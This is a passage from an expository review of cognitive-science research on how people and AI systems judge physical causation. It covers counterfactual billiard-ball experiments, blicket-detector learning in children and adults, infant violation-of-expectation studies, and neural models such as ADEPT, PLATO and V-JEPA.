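People who rated causes first also gave A some credit when B would have gone in anyway, which suggests that the simple comparison leaves something out. This is clearer when one ball hits a second, which then knocks a resting target ball through the gate. The simple comparison gives the second ball little credit even though it struck the target, because without it the first ball would probably have hit the target itself.

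Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues therefore added further tests, each of which edits the scene differently. The *whether* test is the one above: remove the candidate and see if the outcome changes. The *how* test shifts the candidate's starting position very slightly and checks whether the target arrives at a different time or place. The *sufficiency* test removes the other candidate and asks whether this one would then have made the difference alone. (A fourth test, for robustness, checks whether the candidate would still have mattered if the other ball had started somewhere slightly different. In these clips its results were so close to those of the whether test that the researchers left it out.) If removing a ball would not have changed even the time or place of the target's arrival, the ball gets only a baseline score. For the others, the fitted formula is roughly

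rating = 11.0 + 29.0 × whether + 25.3 × how + 32.0 × sufficiency.

In the chain, the first ball scores 1 on whether, 1 on how and 0.67 on sufficiency, which gives a rating of about 87. The second ball scores 0.34, 1 and 0 on the same measures, which gives a rating of about 46.

The researchers tested this on 32 clips with two candidate balls, and 41 people rated how responsible each ball was. They chose the weights to fit these ratings, so comparing the versions is more informative than any single number.

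| What the model uses | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Whether | 0.61 |
| Whether and how | 0.82 |
| Whether, how and sufficiency | 0.87 |
| Ten visible features, no counterfactuals | 0.77 |

Another 80 people judged what would have happened without one of the balls. These scenes were harder because the two remaining balls might collide. The model needed about twice as much noise to match people's answers. Adding noise raised the correlation only from 0.83 to 0.86, but it reduced the typical error from 30 points to 20.

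The model also explains some disagreements between people. In one clip, a ball knocks away another that was about to block the target. Some people gave the helpful ball almost no responsibility and others gave it a lot. That ball scores high on "whether" and zero on "how", so people would judge it differently if they weigh the two differently.

The formula fails most clearly in cases of *preemption*, where one ball knocks the target in just before another ball would have done the same. Nearly everyone gave the first ball the highest possible rating and the late one zero. The formula gives the first ball only about 75, because the target would have gone in without it. People may be leaving the late ball out of their mental picture, but not simply because it did nothing, since the brick also did nothing and its position greatly changed their ratings. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that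 people might ignore potential causes that did nothing but still consider potential obstacles that did nothing, though they leave the problem open.

### Rival accounts of the same ratings

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte argued in the 1940s that people see causation directly, much as they see motion. When one disc touches another and the second moves off at once, viewers immediately have the impression that the first launched it. Watching many launches changes how people see later ones in the same part of the visual field, which is good evidence that vision handles such events early. But causal ratings changed with the position of the brick even though the collision looked the same, so they don't come straight from this impression. Michotte's account, however, is about whether A made B move, while the experiments ask whether A got B through a gate, so people may well perceive the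 first and work out the second.

People's first impression of what caused an event sometimes differs from their considered judgment. Wolff and Shepard showed people an animation in which a man hits a fire hydrant just as the lights of a town go out. Almost everyone felt for an instant that he had caused the blackout, but most concluded that he hadn't. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that even the instant impression could come from a very short simulation. In Michotte's display, the viewer has just seen the second disc at rest and only needs to imagine it staying there a moment longer. It would be hard to distinguish this account from Michotte's using ratings alone.

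A second family of theories explains causal judgments by the transfer of force. In Phillip Wolff's version, a fan causes a toy boat to reach a marker if the boat was heading elsewhere and the wind redirected it to the marker. If the boat was already on course and the wind came from behind, the fan only "enabled" it to get there. Because the forces are identical within each pair of billiard clips, this theory predicts identical ratings. Its defenders could reply that a ball with a brick in front of it has no tendency to reach the gate, but knowing that the brick would have stopped the ball means knowing a counterfactual. Wolff and his collaborators later added "virtual forces", which would have acted had things been different, to explain how an absence can be a cause.

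Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Shultz found in 1982 that a plausible mechanism influenced people's causal judgments far more than the timing of events did. Chang (2009) had people judge an agent who either pushed a toy train into a house of cards or opened a gate that would have stopped it. People rated the agent the same in both cases, and lower when a second train would have knocked the cards over anyway. These results are hard to explain with force theories. The equal ratings are also somewhat hard to explain with the how test, which predicts a higher rating for the person who pushed the train.

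The remaining alternative is that people judge causes by simple rules about what happened. A rule about speed, for instance, predicts that a fast ball gets more credit than a slow one even if the target was going in regardless. The ten-feature model in the last row of the table combined rules of this kind from the psychologist Peter White, including initial speed, contact and changes of direction. It did worse than the three counterfactual tests despite having more adjustable weights. Its most useful feature by far was whether a ball transferred force to the target, which in these clips is the same variable as the how test.

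A cleverer rule, such as "if something blocks B's old path, give A the credit," could still match the ratings in the brick clips. People using it would answer a counterfactual question without simulating anything. The paired clips therefore show that people's causal judgments depend on what would have happened, which is strong evidence for a causal model, but they can't show that people find the answer by simulation.

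### Where people look

Eye movements give better evidence about this because they show what people do while still working out an answer. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues tracked the eyes of people watching 18 collisions, each shown twice, and analysed data from 30 people in three groups of ten. One group judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A, another judged whether A caused or prevented the outcome, and a third judged only what happened, such as whether B went through the middle of the gate.

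Before the balls met, 22 per cent of the first group's rapid eye movements landed near the path that B would have taken without A. The figure was 23 per cent for the group that judged causes, although their question did not mention A's absence, and 6 per cent for the group that judged only the outcome. People looked along that path more often when it was harder to tell whether B would have gone in. Among the ten people who judged causes, those who looked there more also gave ratings closer to the model's (a correlation of 0.79, though the group was very small).

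The eye movements are stronger evidence than a good fit because a fit concerns only the final answer, and quite different procedures can give the same answer. People looked at a part of the table where B was not and, after the collision, never would be. They would have no reason to look there if they judged causes by force transfer alone. All three groups watched the same clips, so the motion can't explain why their eye movements differed.

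One gap in the evidence is that the looks counted here came before the collision, so strictly speaking they reflected predictions about where B would go without A. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that this is the best time to collect information for the later question. After the collision, A often rolled along the path B would have taken, which makes looks hard to classify. Another gap is that viewers may not have needed to imagine B at each point along its path. A ball on a frictionless table travels in a straight line until it hits something, so a viewer could extend that line to the wall by eye and see whether it meets the gate. Eye movements that kept pace with B along its imagined path would be better evidence of step-by-step simulation.

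### Whether machines can remove and rerun

However people do it, a learning system needs to represent the scene as separate objects for this task, remove one, rerun the scene with the others starting as they did, and compare the results. A system that only predicts what comes next in videos doesn't need to remove an object. The counterfactual simulation model doesn't explain how a system could learn any of this, since it starts with a finished physics engine.

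CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of objects colliding on a tabletop, includes questions about what would happen without a given object. *PhysMind* (2026), which turns videos into runnable simulations, explains that these questions are hard because removing one object can prevent a collision and so change every collision after it. *Asking the World* (2026) uses 1,000 of these videos and 4,280 questions to test another system that builds a model of the scene.

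*PhysEvolve* (2026) uses soft objects instead. A typical question asks which pit a ball would fall into if a floating wall and the other balls were removed. A model with eight billion parameters answered 54 of 122 such questions correctly. After training with runnable simulated worlds, it answered 63 correctly. On 300 questions about predicting collisions, its accuracy fell from 54 to 52 per cent after the training. The model is small, so its scores are a poor guide to what the largest systems can do.

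Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *CogGym*. They gave 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the material from 258 psychology experiments and measured how much of the variation in people's average answers each model accounted for. On video experiments the best model accounted for 43 per cent, while the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the other half's answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on physical reasoning, where it accounted for 24 per cent on video.

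These scores measure how closely a model's answers match people's, so a model that predicted the physics perfectly would also lose points, as the noise-free simulations did. But on the 11 experiments with an accuracy score, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73 per cent of the time and people 79 per cent, so superhuman ability is unlikely to explain the gap. Wu and colleagues note that the models may have trouble following moving objects, in which case the low scores would be weak evidence about whether they can rerun a scene.

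Video editing tests the ability more directly, because the system has to produce the altered scene. Many tools can erase an object and fill in the background, but when they erase the middle tiles from a line of falling dominoes, the later tiles may still fall. *BeyondMasks* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, reports a gap between how realistic the edited videos look and how well they follow cause and effect. Motamed, Harvey and colleagues (*VOID*, 2026) tried to close this gap by training a video generator on about 6,400 pairs of scenes. To make the pairs with colliding objects, they simulated a scene, removed an object, and reran the simulation from the same start.

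Across 125 comparisons on real videos, people chose the new system's result 65 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for the next best of seven systems. It also handled effects missing from its training pairs, such as a balloon floating away once the person holding it is gone. A language model that can interpret video, usually Gemini 3 Pro, marks the parts of the picture that the removal should affect, but most of the improvement seems to come from the training. With Gemini 3 Pro as judge, the tool that Motamed and colleagues started from scored 2.30 out of 5 for physics. Training on the paired scenes raised this to 3.30 without the marked regions and 3.66 with them.

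## Working out which blocks switch on a machine

The counterfactual simulation model starts with a physics engine that already contains the rules of collisions. But people have to learn what causes what, often without seeing how a cause works. Someone who flips an unfamiliar switch and sees a lamp come on learns what the switch does without seeing how it is connected to the lamp. Psychologists study this kind of learning with the *blicket detector*, a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks touch it. The experimenter calls those blocks "blickets", but they look like any other block, so a child has to work out which ones they are from what the box does.

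In *Detecting blickets*, Gopnik and Sobel (2000) introduced the box to children aged two to four. In 2001, Gopnik, Sobel and Schulz used it to show children evidence that would mislead anyone who only counted how often things happen together. Block A set off the box by itself, block B did nothing by itself, and then the two together set it off twice. The box had lit up two of the three times B was on it, but three- and four-year-olds said A was a blicket and B was not. Children of this age also used such evidence when the experimenter asked them to make the box stop, which is a question about intervention in Pearl's sense.

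### Updating beliefs about two blocks

In a harder test called *backwards blocking*, A and B set off the box together, and then A sets it off alone. Children often conclude that A is a blicket and B is not, although B has not touched the box again. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues explained this inference in *Bayes and blickets* (2011) using small causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. With two blocks there are four possible graphs: no arrows to the light, an arrow from A, one from B, or arrows from both.

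The account assumes that each block has the same prior probability ρ of being a blicket, whatever the other blocks are, and that the box lights up exactly when at least one blicket is on it. The learner then updates the probability of each graph h after seeing data d by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′),

where the sum runs over all four graphs. Because the box is perfectly reliable, P(d | h) is either 1 or 0. Updating therefore means crossing out the graphs that the evidence contradicts and rescaling the rest so that they add up to 1. With ρ = 0.2, the numbers are as follows.

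| Which blocks are blickets | At the start | A and B together light the box | Then A alone lights it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Only B | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| **Probability for A** | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1 |
| **Probability for B** | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The first event raises the probability that each block is a blicket. The second shows that A could have lit the box alone, so the probability for B returns to its starting value. If blickets were common, with ρ = 0.8, the probability for B would rise only to 0.83 before falling back to 0.8, and the learner should still think that B is probably a blicket. The account therefore predicts that people who see identical events will reach different conclusions if they differ in how common they think blickets are.

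Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik tested this prediction in 2004. Children first saw either two or ten of twelve blocks set off the box, and then saw the backwards blocking events with two new blocks. *Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children's Reasoning about Possibility* (Sobel, 2011) reports that four-year-olds called B a blicket about 20 per cent of the time when blickets were rare and about 80 per cent when they were common. Three-year-olds did so about 80 per cent of the time in both cases. Griffiths and colleagues ran a version with 60 college students, who looked for "super pencils" that set off a disguised coffee maker. The share of super pencils ranged from one in six to five in six, and the students' ratings correlated at 0.97 with the Bayesian predictions, although the model had no free parameters to adjust.

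Someone could reach the same answers here with a heuristic, by working out what is certain (A is a blicket) and guessing the rest from how common blickets are. Bayesian updating gives B that same probability. Griffiths and colleagues therefore showed 20 other students evidence in which nothing was certain. Super pencils were rare, A and B set off the detector together, and then A and C did. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being a super pencil should then be 0.88 for A and 0.27 for each of the others. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students rated A 6.7 on average and the other two 3.4. They had rated the pencils about 2.5 at first, and B 4.6 after the first event, so their ratings rose and fell when they should have, but less sharply than Bayes' rule predicts.

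Sixteen four-year-olds saw the same pattern with blocks, and they chose A more often than B and C. After seeing a new pair of blocks set off the box once, they called both blocks blickets 87 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in the Bayesian calculation. The Bayesian account therefore predicts which blocks children favour much better than it predicts how strongly they favour them. Griffiths and colleagues don't suppose that children calculate with Bayes' rule.

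### Knowing how the box works

Sobel's explanation is that three-year-olds don't yet assume that something stable in a blicket makes the box go. Without this assumption, the evidence about B isn't ambiguous, and they rely on the fact that the box lit up when B was on it. He and a colleague tested this by using liking, which three-year-olds understand well. They gave the box cardboard eyes and a name, Mr. Blicket. It lit up in response to the experimenter as if they were talking, and the experimenter told children that it would show them which things it liked. When Mr. Blicket liked most blocks, 93 per cent of three-year-olds said he liked B, and when he liked few, 44 per cent did. In the same experiment, the figure was 72 per cent with an ordinary box and rare blickets, and also when the lights meant that Mr. Blicket was "thinking about" a block, which three-year-olds find harder to understand.

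Adults, too, interpret the same events differently depending on how they think the machine works. Griffiths and colleagues showed 24 students a detector that either always responded to a super pencil or sometimes failed to. The students then saw pencil A set off the detector alone, pencil B fail to do so alone, and the two set it off together. Those with the reliable detector rated B's likelihood of being a super pencil at 0.6 out of 10. Those with the unreliable one rated it 3.8, since a single failure did not rule B out.

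We would expect this dependence on prior beliefs if people learn causes with the help of an intuitive theory. Simulation explains it less easily, because there is nothing to simulate between a block touching the box and the light coming on. A child can imagine putting a block on the box and seeing it light up, but only after learning which blocks work. Preschoolers can even give up an assumption that fits everyday physics. Kushnir and Gopnik (2007), in *Conditional probability versus spatial contiguity in causal learning*, found that new evidence could override children's assumptions about whether a block has to be close to a toy to activate it. These results leave open whether people simulate falling towers, where they can see how the parts push on each other.

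### Learning that it takes two blocks

A microwave starts only if it is plugged in and someone presses the button. A person who knows that appliances generally work this way will check both when a new speaker doesn't turn on. Psychologists call such a belief about what kind of rule to expect an *overhypothesis*. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) tested whether children can learn an overhypothesis from a few events.

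The main experiment tested 74 children, mostly four and five years old, and 82 students. One group first saw training events in which any blicket set off the box (the one-block rule), a second saw events in which it took two blickets together (the two-block rule), and a third saw no training events. Everyone then saw the same events with three new blocks, D, E and F. The box stayed off for D alone three times and for E alone once, then went on for D and F together, for all three together, and for D and F again. Under the one-block rule, F must be the blicket and D can't be. Under the two-block rule, D and F are both blickets, and E might be.

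After training on the two-block rule, 92 per cent of the children called D a blicket, against 25 per cent of the adults. When asked to turn on the box, 21 of 25 children used more than one block, while 18 of 28 adults used only one. Children who had learned the one-block rule never used more than one block. This is good evidence that they understood the rule, because F had never been on the box alone, and children who copied what had worked would have put D and F on together.

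The adults also chose single blocks when they had to act, so their answers didn't just reflect a strict reading of the word "blicket". The trouble also appeared without machines, when another 27 students saw flowers make a toy bear sneeze in the same two-flower pattern. Of these, 25 blamed F and none blamed D.

Lucas and colleagues describe the difference between children and adults with a curve that gives the probability of the light for any number n of blickets on the box:

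P(light | n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b))).

Here b is roughly how many blickets it takes to switch on the box, and g is how sharply the box switches from off to on. People's answers about the blocks depend on what values of b they expect. For adults, the best fit had an average b of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, so they were almost certain that one blicket was enough. For children, the average was 1.2 and the variance 1.9, which allows for many kinds of box. Adults have presumably met so many things with a single sufficient cause that a few odd events don't change their minds. But the researchers chose these numbers to fit the answers, so the numbers describe the difference between adults and children without explaining it. Lucas and colleagues point out that children might instead start with the same expectations as adults but be quicker to try unlikely ideas.

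### Associations, hints and small samples

The main alternative explanation is associative learning, in which children just strengthen or weaken the link between each block and the light. In the best-known version, the Rescorla–Wagner model, a block's link changes only when the block is present, so seeing A light the machine by itself can't weaken B's link. Newer versions weaken the links of absent blocks and can produce backwards blocking, but they don't explain why children's answers depend on how common blickets are.

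The evidence for backwards blocking in the youngest children is also weaker than it first seemed. The 2004 study compared children's opinion of B after A worked alone with their opinion after A failed alone. The difference could arise because A's failure made B look better, not because A's success made B look worse. In 2009, McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues used a fairer comparison, in which an unrelated block worked alone. Five- and six-year-olds still showed backwards blocking, but four-year-olds did not.

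Benton, Kamper and colleagues, in *Don't throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, tested whether children reason differently when they have more to keep track of. Sixty-three five- and six-year-olds saw three blocks switch on a machine together, and then half of them saw one of the blocks work alone while the other half saw it fail alone. Those who saw it work then thought the other two blocks were less likely to work, but those who saw it fail didn't change their judgements of the other two. In a second experiment, another 64 children saw two of the three blocks tried together in the second step, which worked for half of the children and failed for the rest. Neither half showed any sign of revising their judgements. A simple associative network fitted the answers slightly better than a Bayesian model, with typical errors of 0.15 against 0.17 in the first experiment and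 0.13 against 0.16 in the second. Beaton and Benton (2024), in *Dancing on the ceiling*, used only two blocks. The Bayesian model fitted their 33 five-year-olds better in all three conditions, while the associative one fitted their 26 four-year-olds better in two of the three.

These groups are small, with about nine four-year-olds in each condition, and the margins in the larger study are narrow. But the pattern makes sense if children reason about whole causal graphs when there are few of them and rely on associations when there are many. Each extra block adds one association but doubles the number of graphs, from four for two blocks to sixteen for four. Associations alone can't explain the result on the two-block rule. The box had lit up half the time when D was on it and half the time when E was, yet children called D a blicket more often than E (92 against 68 per cent).

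The experimenters also gave children a lot of help. In the study with 16 four-year-olds, they told the children that most blocks weren't blickets, had them sort blocks into labelled boxes, and explained that a blicket could set off the machine with a non-blicket beside it. Lucas and colleagues told children that blickets have "blicketness" inside them, to suggest that two blickets together might have enough to set off the machine. Adults got the same hint and still resisted the two-block rule, so the hint can't explain the age difference, but children might not have found the rule without it. Wente and colleagues (2017) note that the studies in which younger learners did better had all tested children from similar, fairly well-off families.

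### Adults and language models choosing their own tests

The adults in the experiments above only watched. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults run their own tests on a machine with four objects, two of which were active. Of the 51 who faced the two-object rule, 34 worked out both the rule and the active objects, as did 48 of the 51 who faced the one-object rule. For the two-object rule, 69 per cent of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, against 45 per cent of a second group who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12 per cent of them succeeded, perhaps because results from tests they hadn't chosen were confusing. So adults can learn the unusual two-object rule when they gather the evidence themselves, though Samiei and colleagues also told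 everyone the two possible rules before asking them to choose.

The two-object rule would take longer to find even for someone with no bias against it. Four objects allow 16 sets of active objects, so two rules give 32 possibilities. If the first object tested lights the machine by itself, nine of the 32 remain. But when the machine needs two objects, every test of a single object fails, and the first failure leaves 23.

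Researchers have given language models the same kind of puzzle since at least 2022. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) includes written prompts that describe a striped machine with the two-block rule and a dotted one with the one-block rule, followed by a question about which one a new machine resembles. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews such work and reports that GPT-3 and PaLM could not infer the causes from observations alone. In 2025, GX-Chen, Lin and others let language agents choose their own tests. According to the same review, the agents reliably found the one-block rule but failed on the two-block rule, much as adults do.

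Samiei and colleagues gave six newer models the same tests as their adults, with 24 attempts at each rule.

| Who ran the tests | One-object rule solved | Two-object rule solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
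| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

Most of the models had the same difficulty as adults, usually to a greater degree. GPT-5, however, solved the two-object rule 92 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the adults, and its successful attempts took about as many tests as theirs (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models fell short of the "top" humans, but they define these as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. GPT-5's success is also hard to interpret, because it might have recognised the puzzle from accounts of the old experiments in its training data, even though the researchers called the active objects "nexioms" instead of blickets so that nobody would bring knowledge of those experiments to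 the task.

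## Impossible events shown to infants and to neural networks

Babies can't follow the instructions in a blicket experiment, so psychologists study what they expect of objects by staging a physically impossible event and timing how long they look at it. This method, called *violation of expectation*, treats longer looking as a sign of surprise, and surprise as evidence of what the baby expected. Around 2018, machine learning researchers began giving neural networks the same test, using prediction error instead of looking time.

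### Screens, boxes and barriers

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen hinged to the floor, which swung back and forth through a half-circle until the infants lost interest. Then the experimenters put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full half-circle as if the box were no longer there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though it repeated the movement they had just lost interest in. This suggests that they expected the hidden box to go on existing (*permanence*) and the screen not to pass through it (*solidity*).

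In 1992, Spelke and others reported similar results for objects that turn up on the far side of a solid barrier. To test *continuity*, the principle that objects move along connected paths, researchers use two pillars. An object goes behind one pillar and comes out from behind the other without crossing the gap between them. From the age of two and a half months, infants look longer at this than at an ordinary crossing, according to *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022). By about six months, according to *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence*, they also expect a liquid to get through a barrier that would stop a solid object.

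Téglás and colleagues (2011) asked whether infants' surprise comes in degrees. Twelve-month-olds watched three identical objects and one odd one bounce around in a container with an opening. *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information* reports that the infants looked longer when the odd one came out. The researchers also varied how long a cover hid the container before the exit. After a very short wait, the object nearest the opening is most likely to leave, whatever its kind, but after a long wait the objects have mixed and only the number of each kind matters. The infants' looking times shifted in the same way and fitted a probabilistic model that assumed little more than that objects move continuously and somewhat unpredictably. A rule such as "rare things are surprising" can't explain why the length of the wait mattered, so this is some of the best evidence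 that infants' expectations come from something like the noisy physics engine.

Stahl and Feigenson (2015) found that surprise also affects what infants do next. Eleven-month-olds saw an object behave normally, or appear to pass through a wall or hover without support. They were better at learning a new fact about the object, such as the sound it made, if it had appeared to do something impossible. When they could play with it, those who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it hover tended to drop it. An infant who merely found the display eye-catching would have no reason to test the specific property the object had seemed to violate.

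### Disputes over looking time

Critics such as Haith and Cohen attributed the longer looking to simple perceptual preferences. A screen that swings all the way shows more movement than one that stops early. Infants who are not yet thoroughly bored also often prefer familiar events, and the full swing was familiar. Experimenters try to reduce this preference by repeating the familiar event many times beforehand, but *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the causes of longer looking as still "hotly debated".

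Looking time is also an imprecise measure. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) let six-month-olds get used to an object, then either showed them a new one or secretly switched the old one for another. Infants looked longer in both cases, so looking time couldn't distinguish an impossible switch from a new object. They made more social looks after the secret switch, and Dunn and Bremner consider social looking the better measure.

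In *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016) showed 8- to 11-month-olds an experimenter drawing a red or yellow ball from a container in which none, half or all of the balls were that colour. The infants' total looking time did not depend on how likely the draw was, even though drawing a colour that wasn't in the container should have been impossible. Similar studies had also failed to find an effect on total looking time. Eye tracking did show that the odds affected how long the infants looked at particular parts of the scene.

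Infants may look away from events that are too surprising, so longer looking need not mean greater surprise, and a null result could mean that infants were either unsurprised or overwhelmed. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, in *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012), measured an event's complexity by the negative logarithm of its probability, given what the infant had already seen, and found that infants looked away most when this number was very low or very high. Researchers usually time looking for 30 to 60 seconds, but *Exploring individual differences in infants' looking preferences for impossible events* used a limit of ten seconds because babies watching at home were easily distracted.

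Pupils widen with surprise, but pupil studies have found less evidence of physical expectations in young infants. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* reports that 18-month-olds showed signs of expecting a hidden object to be there but 10-month-olds did not, as in an earlier pupil study by Sirois and Jackson. The method works at 18 months but may be too insensitive for younger infants. Stahl and Feigenson's results make it hard to explain away the reactions of infants near the end of their first year. For infants only a few months old, the evidence comes mostly from looking time, so it is weaker at the ages most important to claims about innateness.

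### Core knowledge

Spelke's *core knowledge* hypothesis holds that humans have a few innate or very early systems, inherited from distant ancestors, for representing objects, agents, number and space. The object system would include permanence, solidity and continuity. The main argument for the hypothesis is that these expectations appear so early, and other species offer some support. In *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, chicks looked about a fifth longer when an object vanished unexpectedly than when it vanished as expected, but they did not look longer when an object appeared unexpectedly. Human infants show the same pattern. The chicks' difference for vanishing objects was not statistically significant on its own.

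The rival view is that infants learn these regularities by watching. By two and a half months, they have spent hundreds of waking hours seeing objects that keep existing, and Piloto and colleagues point out that visual experience affects infants' physical knowledge. Experimenters can't ethically raise babies without objects to see what they would expect, so the question is hard to settle with infants alone. But they can build systems with different amounts of built-in physical knowledge and see which ones learn.

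### ADEPT and its physics engine

ADEPT has the most built-in structure. Smith, Mei and colleagues, in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (2019), gave it a stochastic physics engine and trained only its perception. A neural network divides each frame into objects and represents each one as a rough shape with a size, position, speed and rotation. Screens become thin slabs, and all other objects, such as trucks and toy rabbits, become ellipsoids. These rough shapes let ADEPT handle unfamiliar objects, much as young infants track an object without attending to its exact shape.

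ADEPT then keeps many guesses about the scene, called *particles*, each of which is a complete list of objects and their states, including hidden ones. At every step, the engine moves each particle forward, and ADEPT gives more weight to those that match the new frame. An ordinary engine would never make an object vanish, so it would have no particle left to fit such an event. The designers therefore let each particle change in a lawless way with very small probability, for instance by losing an object. ADEPT's surprise at time t is

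surprise(t) = −log p(x_t | earlier frames) ≈ −log Σ w_m p(o_t | s_m),

where x_t is the frame, o_t is the list of objects that perception extracts from it, s_m is particle m and w_m is its weight.

Suppose a cube goes behind a screen, and the particles in which it is still there have a total weight of 0.99. When the screen drops, these particles give an empty floor a probability of 0.01, since perception sometimes misses objects. The remaining particles, in which the cube has vanished, give it a probability of 0.9. The total probability is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.019, and the surprise is its negative natural logarithm, about 4. If the cube is there, the probability is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.98, and the surprise is only about 0.02. The surprise for the whole video is the highest surprise at any moment.

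The test videos copied eight scenarios from infant research, including the turning screen and the ball behind the wall. *Modeling Expectation Violation* reports that ADEPT assigned higher surprise to the impossible video in 79 per cent of comparisons, against 50 for guessing. Three neural networks that did not represent objects separately scored between 47 and 63 per cent. These networks were trained on the same 1,000 short videos as ADEPT's perception system, which is very little data for a network that must also learn physics. When 60 adults rated some of the videos, ADEPT came close to their accuracy in six of the eight scenarios.

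ADEPT missed some violations of solidity even though it had a rule against objects passing through walls. In some videos where an object ended up on the wrong side of a wall, ADEPT's estimate of the object's position stayed on the near side. It measured the mismatch between the estimated and observed positions as a distance, ignoring the wall, and so treated the violation as a small perceptual error.

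### PLATO and separate objects

PLATO, a model from Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind, learns how objects move rather than using a physics engine. However, it is given information about which pixels belong to each object and which objects match from one frame to the next. One network compresses each object into a code of 16 numbers, and a second predicts each object's next code from its history and its relations to the other objects. Piloto and colleagues measure PLATO's surprise as the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels, summed over the video.

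The training set has 300,000 short computer-generated videos of objects rolling, colliding, falling and going out of sight, but none of the events used in the test. To make the test videos, the team cut up possible videos and spliced the pieces together in impossible orders. The possible and impossible versions therefore contain the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A network can't succeed by spotting an odd picture or a sudden jump, which rules out one of the alternative explanations that make infant studies hard to interpret.

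The researchers also trained a network that compressed the whole scene into a single code as long as all of PLATO's object codes combined. The part that predicts motion had about four million more adjustable parameters than PLATO's, but the network did not represent objects separately.

| Test | PLATO | Network with one code per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia (objects change direction lawfully) | 73% | 69% |
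| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Persistence (hidden objects still exist) | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness (objects keep their shape and so on) | 66% | 49% |

An untrained PLATO did no better than chance, so the object information alone wasn't enough. After training on 50,000 videos, which the researchers count as 28 hours of visual experience, it averaged 75 per cent. PLATO also passed three kinds of test from the ADEPT set without retraining, scoring 77 to 97 per cent.

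Piloto and colleagues suggest that representing objects separately helps because it leads the network to solutions that carry over to new scenes. In preliminary work, the gap between the two networks was much smaller when the training videos resembled the tests. So the advantage of built-in objects may depend on how much the tests differ from the training videos, and a network with enough varied experience might not need them.

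### V-JEPA and the masked video

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with V-JEPA, a network from Meta with no built-in knowledge of objects or physics. In training, V-JEPA receives a video with large blocks missing and predicts their *latent representation*, the compressed internal description that a neural network computes from its input. Because it doesn't have to predict pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

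To measure surprise, the researchers show the trained network C frames and have it predict the next M:

S(t) = ‖p(f(V_t:t+C)) − g(V_t:t+C+M)‖₁.

Here f is the encoder, which encodes the frames seen so far, p is the predictor, and g is a slowly updated copy of f that encodes what actually happened. Only the part of g's output for the future frames is used. The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The average of S over the whole video works best for comparing two nearly identical videos, and the highest value works best for judging a single video.

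On IntPhys, a set of simple computer-made scenes, V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs. The model scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, scored close to chance, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, two models that answer questions about videos in text.

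The team then varied the model's size and training. A model with 115 million parameters, small by current standards, still scored over 85 per cent on IntPhys. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by only about five points. The choice of videos mattered more. Training on clips of simple hand movements left the network almost at chance, while instructional videos, such as cooking lessons, gave the best results. With only 128 hours of these, the network still scored above 70 per cent on every property in IntPhys. However, the researchers kept total computation fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through each hour roughly 2,000 times, more repetition than any infant gets.

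V-JEPA did worst on events in which two objects interact, and on solidity and collisions it did not reliably beat an untrained network. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are rare in the training videos, that the frame rate is too low, or that a system may have to handle objects to learn about them. They also chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each property, so the scores show the network at its best, but using two frames for every property lowered them only slightly.

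### IntPhys 2

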